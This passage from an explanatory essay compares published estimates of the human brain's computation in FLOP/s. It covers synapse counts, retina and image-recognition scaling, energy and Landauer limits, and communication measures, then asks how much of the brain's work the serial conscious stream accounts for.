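Imitating a neuron with a network also doesn't show what the neuron contributes to a task. Carlsmith's analogy is that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't do what a supercomputer does. Nobody measures a neuron's useful work by the difficulty of running the detailed neuron model, which is even harder to run than the network. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023) reports that the detailed model involves many thousands of differential equations per neuron.

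Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test, training a neuron to classify handwritten digits or sequences of sounds. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons do work that normally takes a large network. For now, their original experiment is good evidence that a cortical neuron does more than add up its inputs, but weak evidence for 10^21 FLOP/s.

### Carlsmith's range and the other signals

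Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s rests on the idea that a process inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends to others, so a model that gets those signals right can ignore everything else in the cell. He allows 10^13 to 10^17 for synaptic transmission, the same for firing decisions and at most that much for learning, and ignores the factor of three from adding them. He admits that the limits are neither principled nor fully independent. This method and his others led him to a best guess of about 10^15.

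He argues that the brain's other signals would add little, with varying success:

- **Slow chemical signals.** Neurons release molecules called neuropeptides, which drift through the fluid between cells and affect whole groups of them. Releasing one packet can take several hundred spikes. These signals clearly matter to behaviour, but they are so slow and imprecise that they should be cheap to model.
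- **Glia.** The brain has about as many glial cells as neurons, so at the same cost per cell they would at most double the neurons' share. Each uses only about 3% of a neuron's energy, and many of their signals take seconds. On the other hand, some glial cells respond to individual synaptic events, and a single one may influence two million synapses.
- **Gap junctions.** These channels let current flow directly from one cell to another. They are fast and continuous, so a model may have to update them every millisecond. In that case a single gap junction would cost as much as 1,000 synapses that receive one spike per second. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because experts treat them as minor, which is a weaker argument than a count would be.

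The whole method could also give far too high an answer, because it counts parts without accounting for what they do. Carlsmith tried it on the V100, a computer chip with 2 × 10^10 transistors that runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. One operation per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip can perform only about 10^14 FLOP/s. The method may overestimate the brain's computation too. The activity of a local network of thousands of neurons seems to vary along only about ten independent dimensions, so a model could perhaps treat many neurons as a group. Counting at the wrong level can also give too low an answer if the model leaves out something the brain needs.

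### Compare published estimates

Carlsmith collected earlier estimates by Merkle, Bostrom, Kurzweil, Sarpeshkar and Tegmark, who all used versions of the same multiplication. The last column of this table shows each estimate recalculated for an average of one spike per second.

| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second | Units per event | Published result | At 1 spike per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
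| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 | 10^15 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 | 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^15 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10^16 | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^14 | 200 | 1,000 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | 2.4 × 10^14 | 5 | 50 | 6 × 10^16 | 1.2 × 10^16 |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 10^15 | 1 | 1 | 10^15 | 10^15 |

The comparison is rough because the units differ (Bostrom's are bits, for example), but much of the disagreement comes from the assumed firing rate. With the same rate, every estimate falls between 10^14 and about 10^16 except Kurzweil's 2005 estimate, which allows 1,000 calculations per event for interactions within dendrites.

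Kurzweil's estimate also illustrates the most common error, which is to use a peak firing rate as an average. He assumed that a neuron needs 5 milliseconds to reset after a spike, which limits it to 200 spikes per second, and then treated every neuron as if it always fired at that limit.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) measures the world's computing capacity in units of human brains, using 10^16 FLOP/s per brain with a range of 10^15 to 10^17. Sharma takes these numbers from earlier work, so they add no new evidence. He says that counting only spikes that cross synapses gives the low end, and that adding dendrites and then glia and slow chemical signals raises the estimate by orders of magnitude. Carlsmith also sees dendrites as a major uncertainty, but expects glia and chemical signals to add little.

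The low ends differ by a factor of 100 because they reflect different synapse counts and firing rates. At one operation each time a spike reaches a synapse, 10^15 FLOP/s requires about 10^15 synapses and one spike per second, while Carlsmith's 10^13 assumes 10^14 synapses and 0.1 spikes per second. Estimates for emulation differ even more. Sandberg and Bostrom's range from 10^15 to more than 10^30 FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail.

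Another common error is to confuse neuron counts with synapse counts. Multiplying 86 billion neurons by one spike per second gives 8.6 × 10^10 spikes per second, which undercounts operations because each spike reaches thousands of synapses. Multiplying the total number of synapses by the number of connections per neuron overcounts them, because the total already includes those connections. Running a Hodgkin-Huxley model for each of 86 billion neurons takes about 10^17 FLOP/s. Multiplying the FLOP/s for one neuron by 10^15 synapses instead wrongly gives 10^21, which can be mistaken for the deep-network estimate.

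## Check the count against function, energy and communication

A count of neurons and synapses can be wrong by orders of magnitude if it counts parts at the wrong level, as the transistor count was for a computer chip. Three other methods start instead from how much computing it takes to do the job of one part of the brain, how much energy the brain can use, and how many signals it moves. None is precise, but a badly wrong count should conflict with at least one.

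### Scale up from the retina

In the functional method, it doesn't matter how neurons work, only what they accomplish.

1. Choose a part of the brain whose job a computer program already does.
2. Find how many operations per second the program needs.
3. If the program does the job less well, multiply by a factor for the missing performance.
4. Estimate what share of the brain that part makes up, and divide by it.

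The best-known calculation of this kind is by the roboticist Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*. The retina has about a million output cells, each of which signals edges or movement in a small patch of the image. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for one such detection, and the retina seems to process ten images per second. That makes 10^6 × 100 × 10, or 10^9 instructions per second. Moravec takes the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

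The factor of 100,000 is the least certain number. According to Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), his 1988 book scaled by the number of neurons instead and arrived at 10^13. With 86 billion neurons in the brain and 100 million in the retina, that method gives only about 10^12. Moravec switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Volume is uncertain too. Carlsmith cites a retinal area of 2,500 square millimetres and a thickness of 0.16 millimetres, which would make the brain only about 4,000 times as large as the retina and the total 4 × 10^12. Scaling by synapses gives 10^14 to 10^15.

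Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to the light level and suppresses vision while the eyes jump. Carlsmith therefore looked at two artificial networks trained to predict the spikes of retinal output cells. The networks need roughly 10^7 and 10^8 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, which is at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling these estimates up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

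Carlsmith considers this only weak evidence for a high total. Nobody had established how small such a network could be, and one of the two networks imitated salamander cells. Image-recognition networks that process larger images can run on about 10^10 FLOP/s, and they do some of the retina's work as well as much that the retina doesn't do.

Moravec acknowledged that 10^14 instructions per second, divided among 100 billion neurons, leaves only 1,000 per second for each neuron, which is probably too few to simulate a real one. His estimate is for efficient programs that reproduce the combined work of groups of about 1,000 neurons, so it can't be used as an estimate for an emulation.

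### Does the rest of the brain resemble the retina?

A neuron in the cortex could do more computation than one in the retina, because the retina probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain and its cells have fewer connections than those of the cortex. Signals in the retina also flow mostly in one direction, and the tissue has to be thin and transparent enough to let light through. Moravec argued the opposite, that evolution has probably packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue because vision is so important. Several retina researchers whom Carlsmith consulted were fairly sympathetic to estimating the brain's computation by scaling up from the retina.

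Comparing the computation needed per neuron in different regions is one way to test the assumption. Moravec's estimate for the retina is 10^9 instructions per second for 10^8 neurons, or 10 per neuron. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil used a simulation of part of the cerebellum that needed 10^8 calculations per second for 10^4 neurons, or 10,000 per neuron. Extrapolated to the whole brain, this gives 10^15 calculations per second. The thousandfold difference per neuron shows how much the answer depends on the program one starts with. It doesn't prove that the cerebellum computes more, because the simulation may contain more detail than the function requires.

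Kurzweil also scaled up from a program that locates sounds. The program needs 10^11 calculations per second, and he assumed that it covers 0.1% of the brain, which gives 10^14 for the whole brain. His better-known figure of about 10^16 comes from counting synapses, so it doesn't independently support that method.

### Scale up from image recognition

Carlsmith's second functional estimate starts from the cortex. EfficientNet-B2, an artificial neural network, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Its top five choices include the right category about 95% of the time, roughly as often as a person's do. It uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures per second, so matching their speed takes about 10^10 FLOP/s.

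The rest of the estimate is mostly guesswork. People know far more than 1,000 categories and handle unusual pictures better than the network does, so in his middle case Carlsmith multiplies by 100, which gives 10^12 FLOP/s. He then supposes that this kind of recognition uses 1% of the visual cortex, which has perhaps 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. That is 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain, so the whole brain would need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Other guesses give results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

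Comparing the two systems has some basis, because features that a network learns from pictures can predict about half of the explainable variation in the spikes of a monkey's primary visual cortex. But the visual cortex does more than classify pictures. In mice, its activity also varies with the animal's movements and with where the animal thinks it is. Carlsmith compares estimating the network's share of the cortex's work to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, a question that may have no sensible answer.

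The estimate also depends on the task chosen. EfficientDet-D7, a network that also locates each object in the picture, uses about 300 times as many operations. In the other direction, the engineer Eric Drexler estimated that speech recognition requires 10^9 FLOP/s and uses more than 0.1% of the brain, which implies less than 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A similar calculation for translation gave 10^13 FLOP/s.

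### Set an upper limit from energy

Physics limits how much information any device can erase with a given amount of energy. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) describes Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit takes at least *kT* ln 2 joules, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, which lowers the device's entropy by *k* ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, which at temperature *T* means absorbing at least *kT* ln 2 of heat.

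At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is 1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, gives a limit of 1.6 × 10^22, but he uses less than half the correct energy per bit. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) counts only the 3.7 watts it assigns to spikes in the cortex and gets 1.2 × 10^21.

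Converting bit erasures into FLOP requires assuming that each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit and that one FLOP is enough to replace that operation. The limit is then 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. This limit would be lower if the brain worked like a digital computer. Combining two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits, which allows just under 10^21 operations per second. Digital circuits also erase intermediate results, about 512 bits for an 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the limit to about 10^19.

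Neither assumption follows from physics. A computer can avoid erasing bits by keeping enough information to reconstruct its inputs, and in principle it can do any computation this way. Carlsmith accepts the limit mainly because the brain's parts seem to waste far too much energy to work like this. A single spike in the cortex dissipates at least 10^10 *kT*. One molecule of ATP releases about 25 *kT*, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain uses at least ten ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP. The brain uses no more than about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second, which would cap it at about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

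The Landauer limit is also very loose. Sandberg uses a simple model to estimate that neurons lose about one bit of information per spike. If 100 billion neurons each spike once per second, the brain loses 10^11 bits per second, about 70 billion times less than the limit. The limit is therefore useful only for checking very high estimates. For example, the deep-network estimate of 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s is below the general limit but above the limit for 8-bit arithmetic. An emulation can exceed any of these limits, because a computer may need many operations to reproduce one physical event in the brain.

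### Divide the energy by the cost of a signal

Dividing the brain's power supply by the energy each signal actually uses gives a lower and more useful figure. *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (Merkle, 1989) does this for spikes travelling along axons. Many axons have an insulating sheath with a gap about every millimetre, and the spike jumps from gap to gap. Each jump discharges a stretch of membrane, which the cell then has to recharge like a small capacitor. Recharging takes an energy of ½*CV*², which is 5 × 10^−15 joules for a capacitance *C* of 9 × 10^−13 farads and a voltage *V* of 0.11 volts. If 10 watts are available for signals, the brain can power 2 × 10^15 jumps per second.

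Merkle then converts jumps into synaptic events. People recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. In that time, a signal travels about 100 millimetres and can cross at most 100 synapses. That suggests one synapse per millimetre, and therefore 2 × 10^15 synaptic events per second.

This conversion is the weak point, because it follows a single path and ignores the branches. If each of 3 × 10^14 synapses took up a millimetre of axon, the brain would contain 300 million kilometres of axon. Even if that axon were only a thousandth of a millimetre thick, it would fill about 240 litres, while a brain's volume is about 1.5 litres. Synapses must be much closer together, so the agreement with synapse counts may be partly luck. Merkle's final range, which also draws on a synapse count and a retina-based estimate of 10^12 to 10^14, is 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second.

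Sandberg reports a calculation by Karlheinz Meier that doesn't need this conversion. At 10^−10 joules per spike, 10^11 spikes per second use 10 watts, and at 10^−14 joules per synaptic event, 10^15 events per second use another 10 watts. Together they use the brain's entire 20 watts, leaving nothing to keep resting cells alive, so the true number of events is probably lower.

According to Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, most of the energy is not used for computation. An earlier version of the study, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, estimates that long-distance communication uses 3.5 watts and computation in the cortex only 0.1 watts. The ratio depends on how one separates communication from computation, which is not obvious in a cell that does both. If only 0.1 watts goes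 to computation, the Landauer limit for the cortex falls to about 3 × 10^19 bits per second. Levy and Calvert also find that neurons compute about 10^8 times less efficiently than is physically possible, which would reduce the rate to about 3 × 10^11 bits per second. That is close to Sandberg's estimate of the information lost, though neither figure is a count of operations.

### Count the signals that move

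If the brain uses more energy to move signals than to compute, communication may be a better basis than arithmetic for comparing brains with computers. Computers also use more energy to move data than to compute with it. Adding two 32-bit numbers can take about 20 femtojoules, and fetching them from memory about 64,000 times as much, according to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*. Even a fast processor sits idle while it waits for data. Merkle had already proposed measuring a brain by the total distance its spikes travel, which by his energy estimate is at most 2 × 10^15 millimetres per second.

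A more common unit is traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how fast a supercomputer searches a large network of points joined by lines, called edges. In a brain, the points are neurons and the edges are synapses, so each synaptic event counts as one traversal. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* puts the brain at 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

To convert this into FLOP/s, AI Impacts compared eight supercomputers, which typically traverse 1.9 billion edges per second for every 10^12 FLOP/s. A brain with the same ratio would perform about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but AI Impacts has not investigated whether brains have this ratio. The conversion assigns about 500 FLOP to each synaptic event, five times the top of Carlsmith's range. Supercomputers are built for heavy arithmetic, so they may do more of it per signal than a brain does.

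The TEPS range also depends on the synapse count, since it comes from multiplying 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. It leaves out how far a signal travels and how much information it carries. Carlsmith would include both in a proper measure of communication, but hasn't worked out such an estimate.

Even a perfect measure of communication wouldn't set an upper limit on computation, because a system can compute a great deal while communicating little. Factoring large numbers is an example, though neurons probably don't solve problems of this kind. Factoring one number of about 800 bits took the equivalent of 900 years on a single processor core, but the number and its prime factors fit in a few lines.

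### The estimates side by side

| Method | Basis | Operations per second for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Counting parts, Carlsmith | Synapses, spikes and neuron models | 10^13–10^17 |
| Function, Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled by neurons | 10^13 |
| Function, Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 |
| Function, Merkle | Retina, scaled by neurons | 10^12–10^14 |
| Function, Kurzweil | Locating sounds | 10^14 |
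| Function, Kurzweil | Simulated cerebellum | 10^15 |
| Function, Carlsmith | Image recognition | 10^13–3 × 10^17 |
| Function, Carlsmith | Networks that predict retinal spikes | 10^16–10^20 |
| Energy, Merkle | Cost of moving a spike | 2 × 10^15 |
| Energy, Landauer limit | 20 watts at body temperature | at most 7 × 10^21 bit erasures |
| Communication, AI Impacts | Synaptic events, supercomputer ratio | 10^16–3 × 10^17 |

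Most of these eleven results fall between 10^13 and 10^17, but they are not independent. Moravec and Merkle both assume about 100 operations per detection in the retina, and the communication estimate starts from a synapse count. The Landauer limit is the most independent result but also the least informative. The functional estimates are the best evidence that a count of parts is not far too low, because programs that do recognisable parts of the brain's work mostly fit within the count's range.

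### Carlsmith's overall judgement

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance, given suitable software, which might be very difficult to write or train. He puts the chance that the brain's tasks require more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. Both probabilities are subjective. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts but warns that they may favour lower estimates than the field as a whole.

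He gives the most weight to the count of parts and finds the arguments that it is too high stronger than the arguments that it is too low. This is partly because a single working program can show that some amount of computing is enough, while showing that an amount is necessary requires ruling out every more efficient program.

Later work has not settled on a better number. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations and by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second to get 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18. Neurons need time to recover after each spike, so they cannot fire faster than this, and few if any sustain such a rate. At one spike per second, the same method gives about 10^14 to 10^15.

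### Is FLOP/s the wrong unit?

Some critics reject the unit altogether. Neurons don't do arithmetic on decimal numbers, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* adds that their behaviour can depend on exact timing, the surrounding chemistry and chance. A reader's comment on AI Impacts' page illustrates how the unit can mislead. Simulating a few large molecules and their surroundings takes a powerful computer, while a cheap chip can perfectly emulate the Z80, an old processor. That difference doesn't mean the molecules compute more than the Z80.

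Carlsmith accepts much of this. He points out that "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" could mean the number needed to do the brain's tasks by any method, in a brain-like way, or with a system engineers could realistically find. It could also mean a rating analogous to a computer's. These numbers may differ widely. His best guess of 10^15 is for one type of brain-like model, so the minimum needed to do the tasks by any method could be lower.

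The objection refutes the claim that a brain "runs at" 10^15 FLOP/s, but FLOP/s is still usable as a budget, because any digital computer that does the brain's work has to perform some number of operations per second. A machine can meet that budget and still fail for lack of memory or communication. Eugene Izhikevich had no room to store the synaptic weights of his large brain simulation, about 10,000 terabytes, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

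## Divide the work between the conscious stream and the rest of the brain

Even if the whole brain performs about 10^15 operations per second and the conscious stream takes about 5 steps per second, the ratio doesn't show that nearly all thinking is unconscious, because a conscious step itself consists of neural operations. Whether the conscious stream or the rest of the brain dominates depends on whether we mean the amount of work, control over the outcome or the time taken. For the amount of work, different ways of counting give very different answers.

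### Count steps or neurons

If the conscious stream takes five steps per second and the whole brain performs 10^15 operations per second, the ratio of steps to operations is 5 × 10^−15. At 20 steps per second, the most that ACT-R allows, the ratio is still only 2 × 10^−14. Neither figure is the conscious stream's share of the brain's work, because each step takes many operations to produce, as each move by a chess program does.

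It makes more sense to count the neurons that carry out a step. Zheng and Meister cite a circuit model by Xiao-Jing Wang in which 2,000 simulated neurons reproduce much of how macaques make simple visual decisions. That is about 2 × 10^−8 of the brain's 86 billion neurons. But according to global workspace theory, a conscious step also involves a broadcast through much of the cortex. The prefrontal cortex has about a billion neurons, or 1% of the brain's total, and the whole cortex has 16 billion, or 19%. The stream's share therefore depends almost entirely on which neurons we assign to it.

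### Compare energy use in thought and at rest

Energy measurements seem not to require this choice. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) puts the brain's power consumption at about 17 watts and the extra power used for goal-directed thought at about 5% of that, or less than one watt. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) presents the 5% as the paper's own result, but it comes from an earlier source. *The restless brain*, a 2015 review by the neurologist Marcus Raichle, also reports that the increase is often less than 5%, and credits Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and colleagues with noticing more than 50 years earlier how little a task changes the total.

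This number is repeated more often than the evidence for the whole brain justifies. In *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap*, Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka (2025) found only a few studies that measured the change in the whole brain's energy use, with results ranging from an increase of about 10% to none. They also reject the popular claim that chess players burn 6,000 kilocalories a day during tournaments. In the laboratory, professional players did not use significantly more energy during a match than while sitting and resting.

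People resting in a scanner still remember last week, plan dinner or notice a pain, so the experiments compare one kind of conscious activity with another. We can't infer from the difference in energy use how much the conscious stream uses in total, or conclude that it uses 5% of the brain's energy.

Some changes in energy use also cancel out in the total. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka report that a task can raise energy use by up to 50% in the regions it engages. Meanwhile, activity falls in the default mode network, a group of regions that is busiest when people aren't concentrating on the outside world. In *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception*, Schölvinck, Howarth and Attwell (2008) calculated from recordings in primates that perceiving a movement or a change in vibration alters local energy use by less than 6%, partly because some neurons fire more while others fire less.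 They say it is unknown how the cortex's energy is divided between conscious and unconscious processing.

Most of the baseline energy seems to go to signalling rather than to keeping cells alive. Jamadar and colleagues attribute 70% of the energy used in grey matter, the tissue that contains most synapses, to signalling. *The restless brain* gives 60 to 80% for the whole brain, though Raichle advises caution about the basis of the estimate. The resting brain is therefore processing a great deal, but nobody knows how much of that processing supports the wandering thoughts of the person in the scanner. In Quanta Magazine, the neuroscientist Jordan Theriault speculates that most of the baseline energy goes towards predicting what the body will need next.

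### Compare waking with anaesthesia

Stopping the stream altogether should be more informative. Chen and Zhang (2021), in *How Energy Supports Our Brain to Yield Consciousness*, report that the brain's glucose use typically falls by 55% under general anaesthesia, 60% in coma and 23% in non-REM sleep. In a study described in *Metabolic Profiles of Propofol and Fospropofol*, volunteers received the anaesthetic propofol until they stopped responding. Their brains' metabolic rate fell by 48 to 58%, with only limited differences between regions.

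Propofol cuts the brain's energy use by about half, but the fall is so even across regions that it suggests the drug suppresses a lot of unconscious processing as well as the stream. The fall could still serve as an upper limit on the stream's share of the brain's energy, provided that no other process uses more energy once the stream stops. By the same reasoning, non-REM sleep would set a stricter limit of 23%, but the stream may not always stop during it, since people woken from it sometimes report thoughts or dreams.

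Ketamine, another anaesthetic, shows how unreliable this method is. *Perioperative Glucose Control in Neurosurgical Patients* reports that ketamine moderately raises the brain's use of oxygen and glucose, so the same subtraction would give the conscious stream a negative share. Patients often describe vivid dreams afterwards, and in those cases ketamine may have altered the stream without stopping it.

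### What people can do without a cerebellum

The cerebellum, which lies under the back of the cortex, holds about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons in about a tenth of the brain's mass. A few people are born without one. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who came to hospital with dizziness and nausea. Scans showed only fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She had not spoken intelligibly until age six or walked until age seven, and she still walked unsteadily and slurred her words a little. But she understood speech, had a husband and a daughter, and showed only mild mental impairment.

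A person can therefore have a conscious stream without four fifths of the usual neurons. The cerebellum may still contribute to conscious thought in other people. A brain that develops without one may reorganise, and people whose cerebellum is damaged in adulthood often have trouble with planning and language as well as movement. Zheng and Meister point out that parts of the cerebellum interact with the prefrontal cortex instead of the motor cortex.

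The cerebellum also performs less than four fifths of the brain's operations, even though it has four fifths of the neurons. The middle case of the count from neurons and synapses assigns 13,000 operations per second to every neuron. At that rate, the cerebellum's neurons account for about 9 × 10^14 operations per second, or just over 40% of the total, before we add their synapses. This share may still be too high, since most of these neurons are tiny.

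### Why the answers disagree

| Way of counting | Share it would give the stream |
|---|---|
| Conscious steps divided by operations | 5 × 10^−15 |
| Neurons in a model decision circuit | 2 × 10^−8 |
| Neurons in the prefrontal cortex | 1% |
| Neurons in the whole cortex | 19% |
| Extra energy for demanding thought | 0–10% |
| Fall in glucose use in non-REM sleep | 23% |
| Fall in glucose use under general anaesthesia | 55% |

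The highest share is about 10^14 times the lowest. More precise measurements wouldn't remove the disagreement, because the stream and the parallel process don't use separate sets of neurons. In the monkeys that traced a curve, neurons in the primary visual cortex first responded to the image and only later distinguished the correct curve. The early response looks like automatic perception and the later one like part of a deliberate step.

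A similar problem arises when someone adds 2 to 4 and decides that the result is larger than 5. The person can report "six" and "larger". Other neurons recognised the digit, kept the goal in memory, or supported competing rules that were not applied. Counting all of these neurons as part of the conscious stream would include much of the visual system, but counting only those that supported the applied rules would leave out most of the work that determined which rule was applied.

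Parallel neural activity thus performs practically all of the brain's operations, including the ones that make up the conscious stream. It would be more useful to know how much of this activity serves the current conscious step and how much serves other purposes, such as posture, breathing or storing memories, but no one has measured this.

### Who controls the outcome

We can test which of two processes decides an outcome by changing one and holding the other fixed. Suppose an experimenter asks people to name the direction of an arrow, then asks them to name the opposite direction instead. The new instruction carries one bit, and it reverses every answer even though the image is the same. Turning the arrow around while keeping the old instruction also reverses every answer. The answer depends on both the instruction and the perception, so neither has more control over it than the other.

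The conscious stream seems to matter most when a rule is new. For example, the blindsight patient GY could name the direction of an arrow he didn't see but couldn't name the opposite direction. Practised actions need less conscious supervision.

A slow stream can still have a large effect, because each selection can change what billions of neurons work on next. But in the hybrid model of thought, only rules that fit the current perceptions and memories compete for selection, so the stream can't select an option that the parallel process never produces.

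### How a short serial stage limits the speed

The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the serial part of a program limits how much parallel processors can speed it up. If a fraction *p* of the running time can be sped up by a factor *s* and the rest can't, the whole program runs 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. This formula is now called Amdahl's law.

Suppose an average conscious step of 200 milliseconds consists of 150 milliseconds of parallel work, such as recognising an object or retrieving a memory, and 50 milliseconds of selecting one action. The parallel fraction *p* is 0.75. Doubling the speed of the parallel work cuts the step to 125 milliseconds, so thought runs 1.6 times as fast. Even if the parallel work took no time, the step would still take 50 milliseconds, so thought could run at most four times as fast, however few neurons the selection uses.

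In this example, selection takes 50 of the 200 milliseconds in each step, so making it instantaneous would save only a quarter of the time. The division into 150 and 50 milliseconds is also an assumption, loosely based on ACT-R's default of 50 milliseconds per production.

The law also shows how much time people lose by having only one stream. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. Suppose a player spends 3 seconds examining each of ten moves and then 6 seconds comparing them, for a total of 36 seconds. A player with ten streams could examine all the moves at once and finish in 9 seconds. More streams wouldn't help unless the player could also divide up the work on a single move. So only 9 of the 36 seconds go to steps that must happen in order, and the other 27 are due to having a single stream.

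### The puzzle of the inner brain

Zheng and Meister ask why the inner brain, the part that makes decisions, doesn't run ten streams at once. The outer brain, which handles the senses and movement, has an obvious use for large numbers of neurons. The primary visual cortex has about a billion, arranged in some 10,000 modules that analyse different small patches of the image in parallel. The prefrontal cortex has about as many neurons in very similar tissue, yet it seems to work on one task at a time.

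By neuron count, it has room for far more. A billion neurons would be enough for 500,000 of Wang's decision circuits, the brains of 5,000 fruit flies, or about 1,500 copies of AlexNet, an artificial network that uses 650,000 units to sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

These comparisons make the prefrontal cortex look more wasteful than it probably is. Wang's circuit picks between options it is given, and doesn't have to find them or decide which question matters. AlexNet's units are not equivalent to neurons. The chess program shows that a low output rate doesn't imply little computation. However, even if a realistic decision took 1,000 times as many neurons as Wang's circuit, the prefrontal cortex could hold 500 circuits of that size. The hard part is explaining why it doesn't run even two of them at once.

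Zheng and Meister consider several explanations:

- **Noisy neurons and spares.** The brain might average over many unreliable neurons or keep copies in case some die. But a single neuron in a monkey's cortex can distinguish two images as precisely as the whole monkey, and a small stroke can abolish vision in part of the visual field, so the brain evidently keeps few spares. If each neuron in Wang's circuit needed 100 real ones, there would still be room for 5,000 circuits.
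- **Evolution.** The first nervous systems probably steered animals towards food and away from predators. An animal is in only one place and can move in only one direction, so it needs one decision at a time. This explains why people perform one action at a time better than why they consider one at a time. A chess player can make only one move but would benefit from examining several in parallel.
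- **A limited central resource.** Psychologists often say that tasks compete for attention or processing capacity. This gives the bottleneck a name but doesn't explain it unless someone identifies the resource, and Zheng and Meister find no convincing proposal.
- **Many small tasks.** Making tea involves 45 brief subtasks, each of which needs different information from the senses and different movements. The prefrontal cortex might contain thousands of modules, each for one kind of subtask, and the machinery to connect them to the rest of the brain.

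The last explanation is the most promising, though Zheng and Meister call it very speculative. It accounts for the number of neurons, since the prefrontal cortex would hold about 10,000 modules if they were the size of those in the visual cortex, and most would be idle at any moment. It might also account for the single stream if the modules have to share the same connections to memory, the senses and the muscles, because two modules using them at once could interfere with each other. In that case, the scarce resource would be communication rather than computation.

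Current experiments can hardly test this, because the animal usually repeats the same choice between two stimuli. Researchers often find that two or three variables describe most of the activity in the animal's prefrontal cortex, but the activity may be that simple only because the task is. Zheng and Meister suggest recording from animals that switch rapidly between many natural tasks. If they are right, different groups of neurons should become active for different tasks.

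### One serial machine, a summary or no single stream

Answers about the stream's share of the work also reflect different views of what the stream is. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Daniel Dennett described the conscious mind as a serial virtual machine running, rather inefficiently, on parallel hardware. A virtual machine is a program that makes one kind of computer behave like another. On this view, the neural operations that carry out a conscious step belong to the stream as a processor's operations belong to the program it runs, so the stream's share could be large. The queue that forms when people make two new choices supports this view, but the view doesn't explain why there is only one stream, since a computer can run several virtual machines at once.

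Alternatively, the stream may summarise the results of parallel work. Many processes would compress their findings, a few of the results would become conscious, and the brain would broadcast those to other processes. The stream would then do only a tiny share of the work. This fits the low information rate of behaviour well, but calling the stream a summary understates its influence, because a broadcast also acts as an instruction when it changes what other processes do next.

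Others deny that there is a single stream. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the mind as a collection of simple agents, none of which can think by itself. Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne argued in 1992 that the brain has no central place where everything comes together and becomes conscious. In one of their examples, a red spot flashes and then a green spot flashes next to it. People see one moving spot that turns green halfway, although the brain has no information about the green spot until it flashes. One could say that the brain delays the experience until both flashes have arrived, or that it revises the memory afterwards. Dennett and Kinsbourne hold that no fact about the brain determines which description is correct.

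If they are right, the stream has no exact boundary, so its share of the work can't be exact either. But the illusion concerns when people become conscious of something, while the evidence for a queue comes from when they respond. An estimate can therefore use the rate of about five choices per second without assuming that consciousness happens at one place or moment. Dennett could also defend both views consistently, because many parallel processes without a centre can still produce actions one at a time.

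### The 1999 debate on the Extropians list

Subscribers to Extropians, a mailing list about life extension and other future technologies, argued over the same issues in 1999. Some hoped to upload their minds to computers, so they had a practical interest in how much processing a brain does. Leitl (1999) wrote in *Neurons vs. Transistors* that uploading by brute force would take many orders of magnitude more computing power than AI, but gave no numbers.

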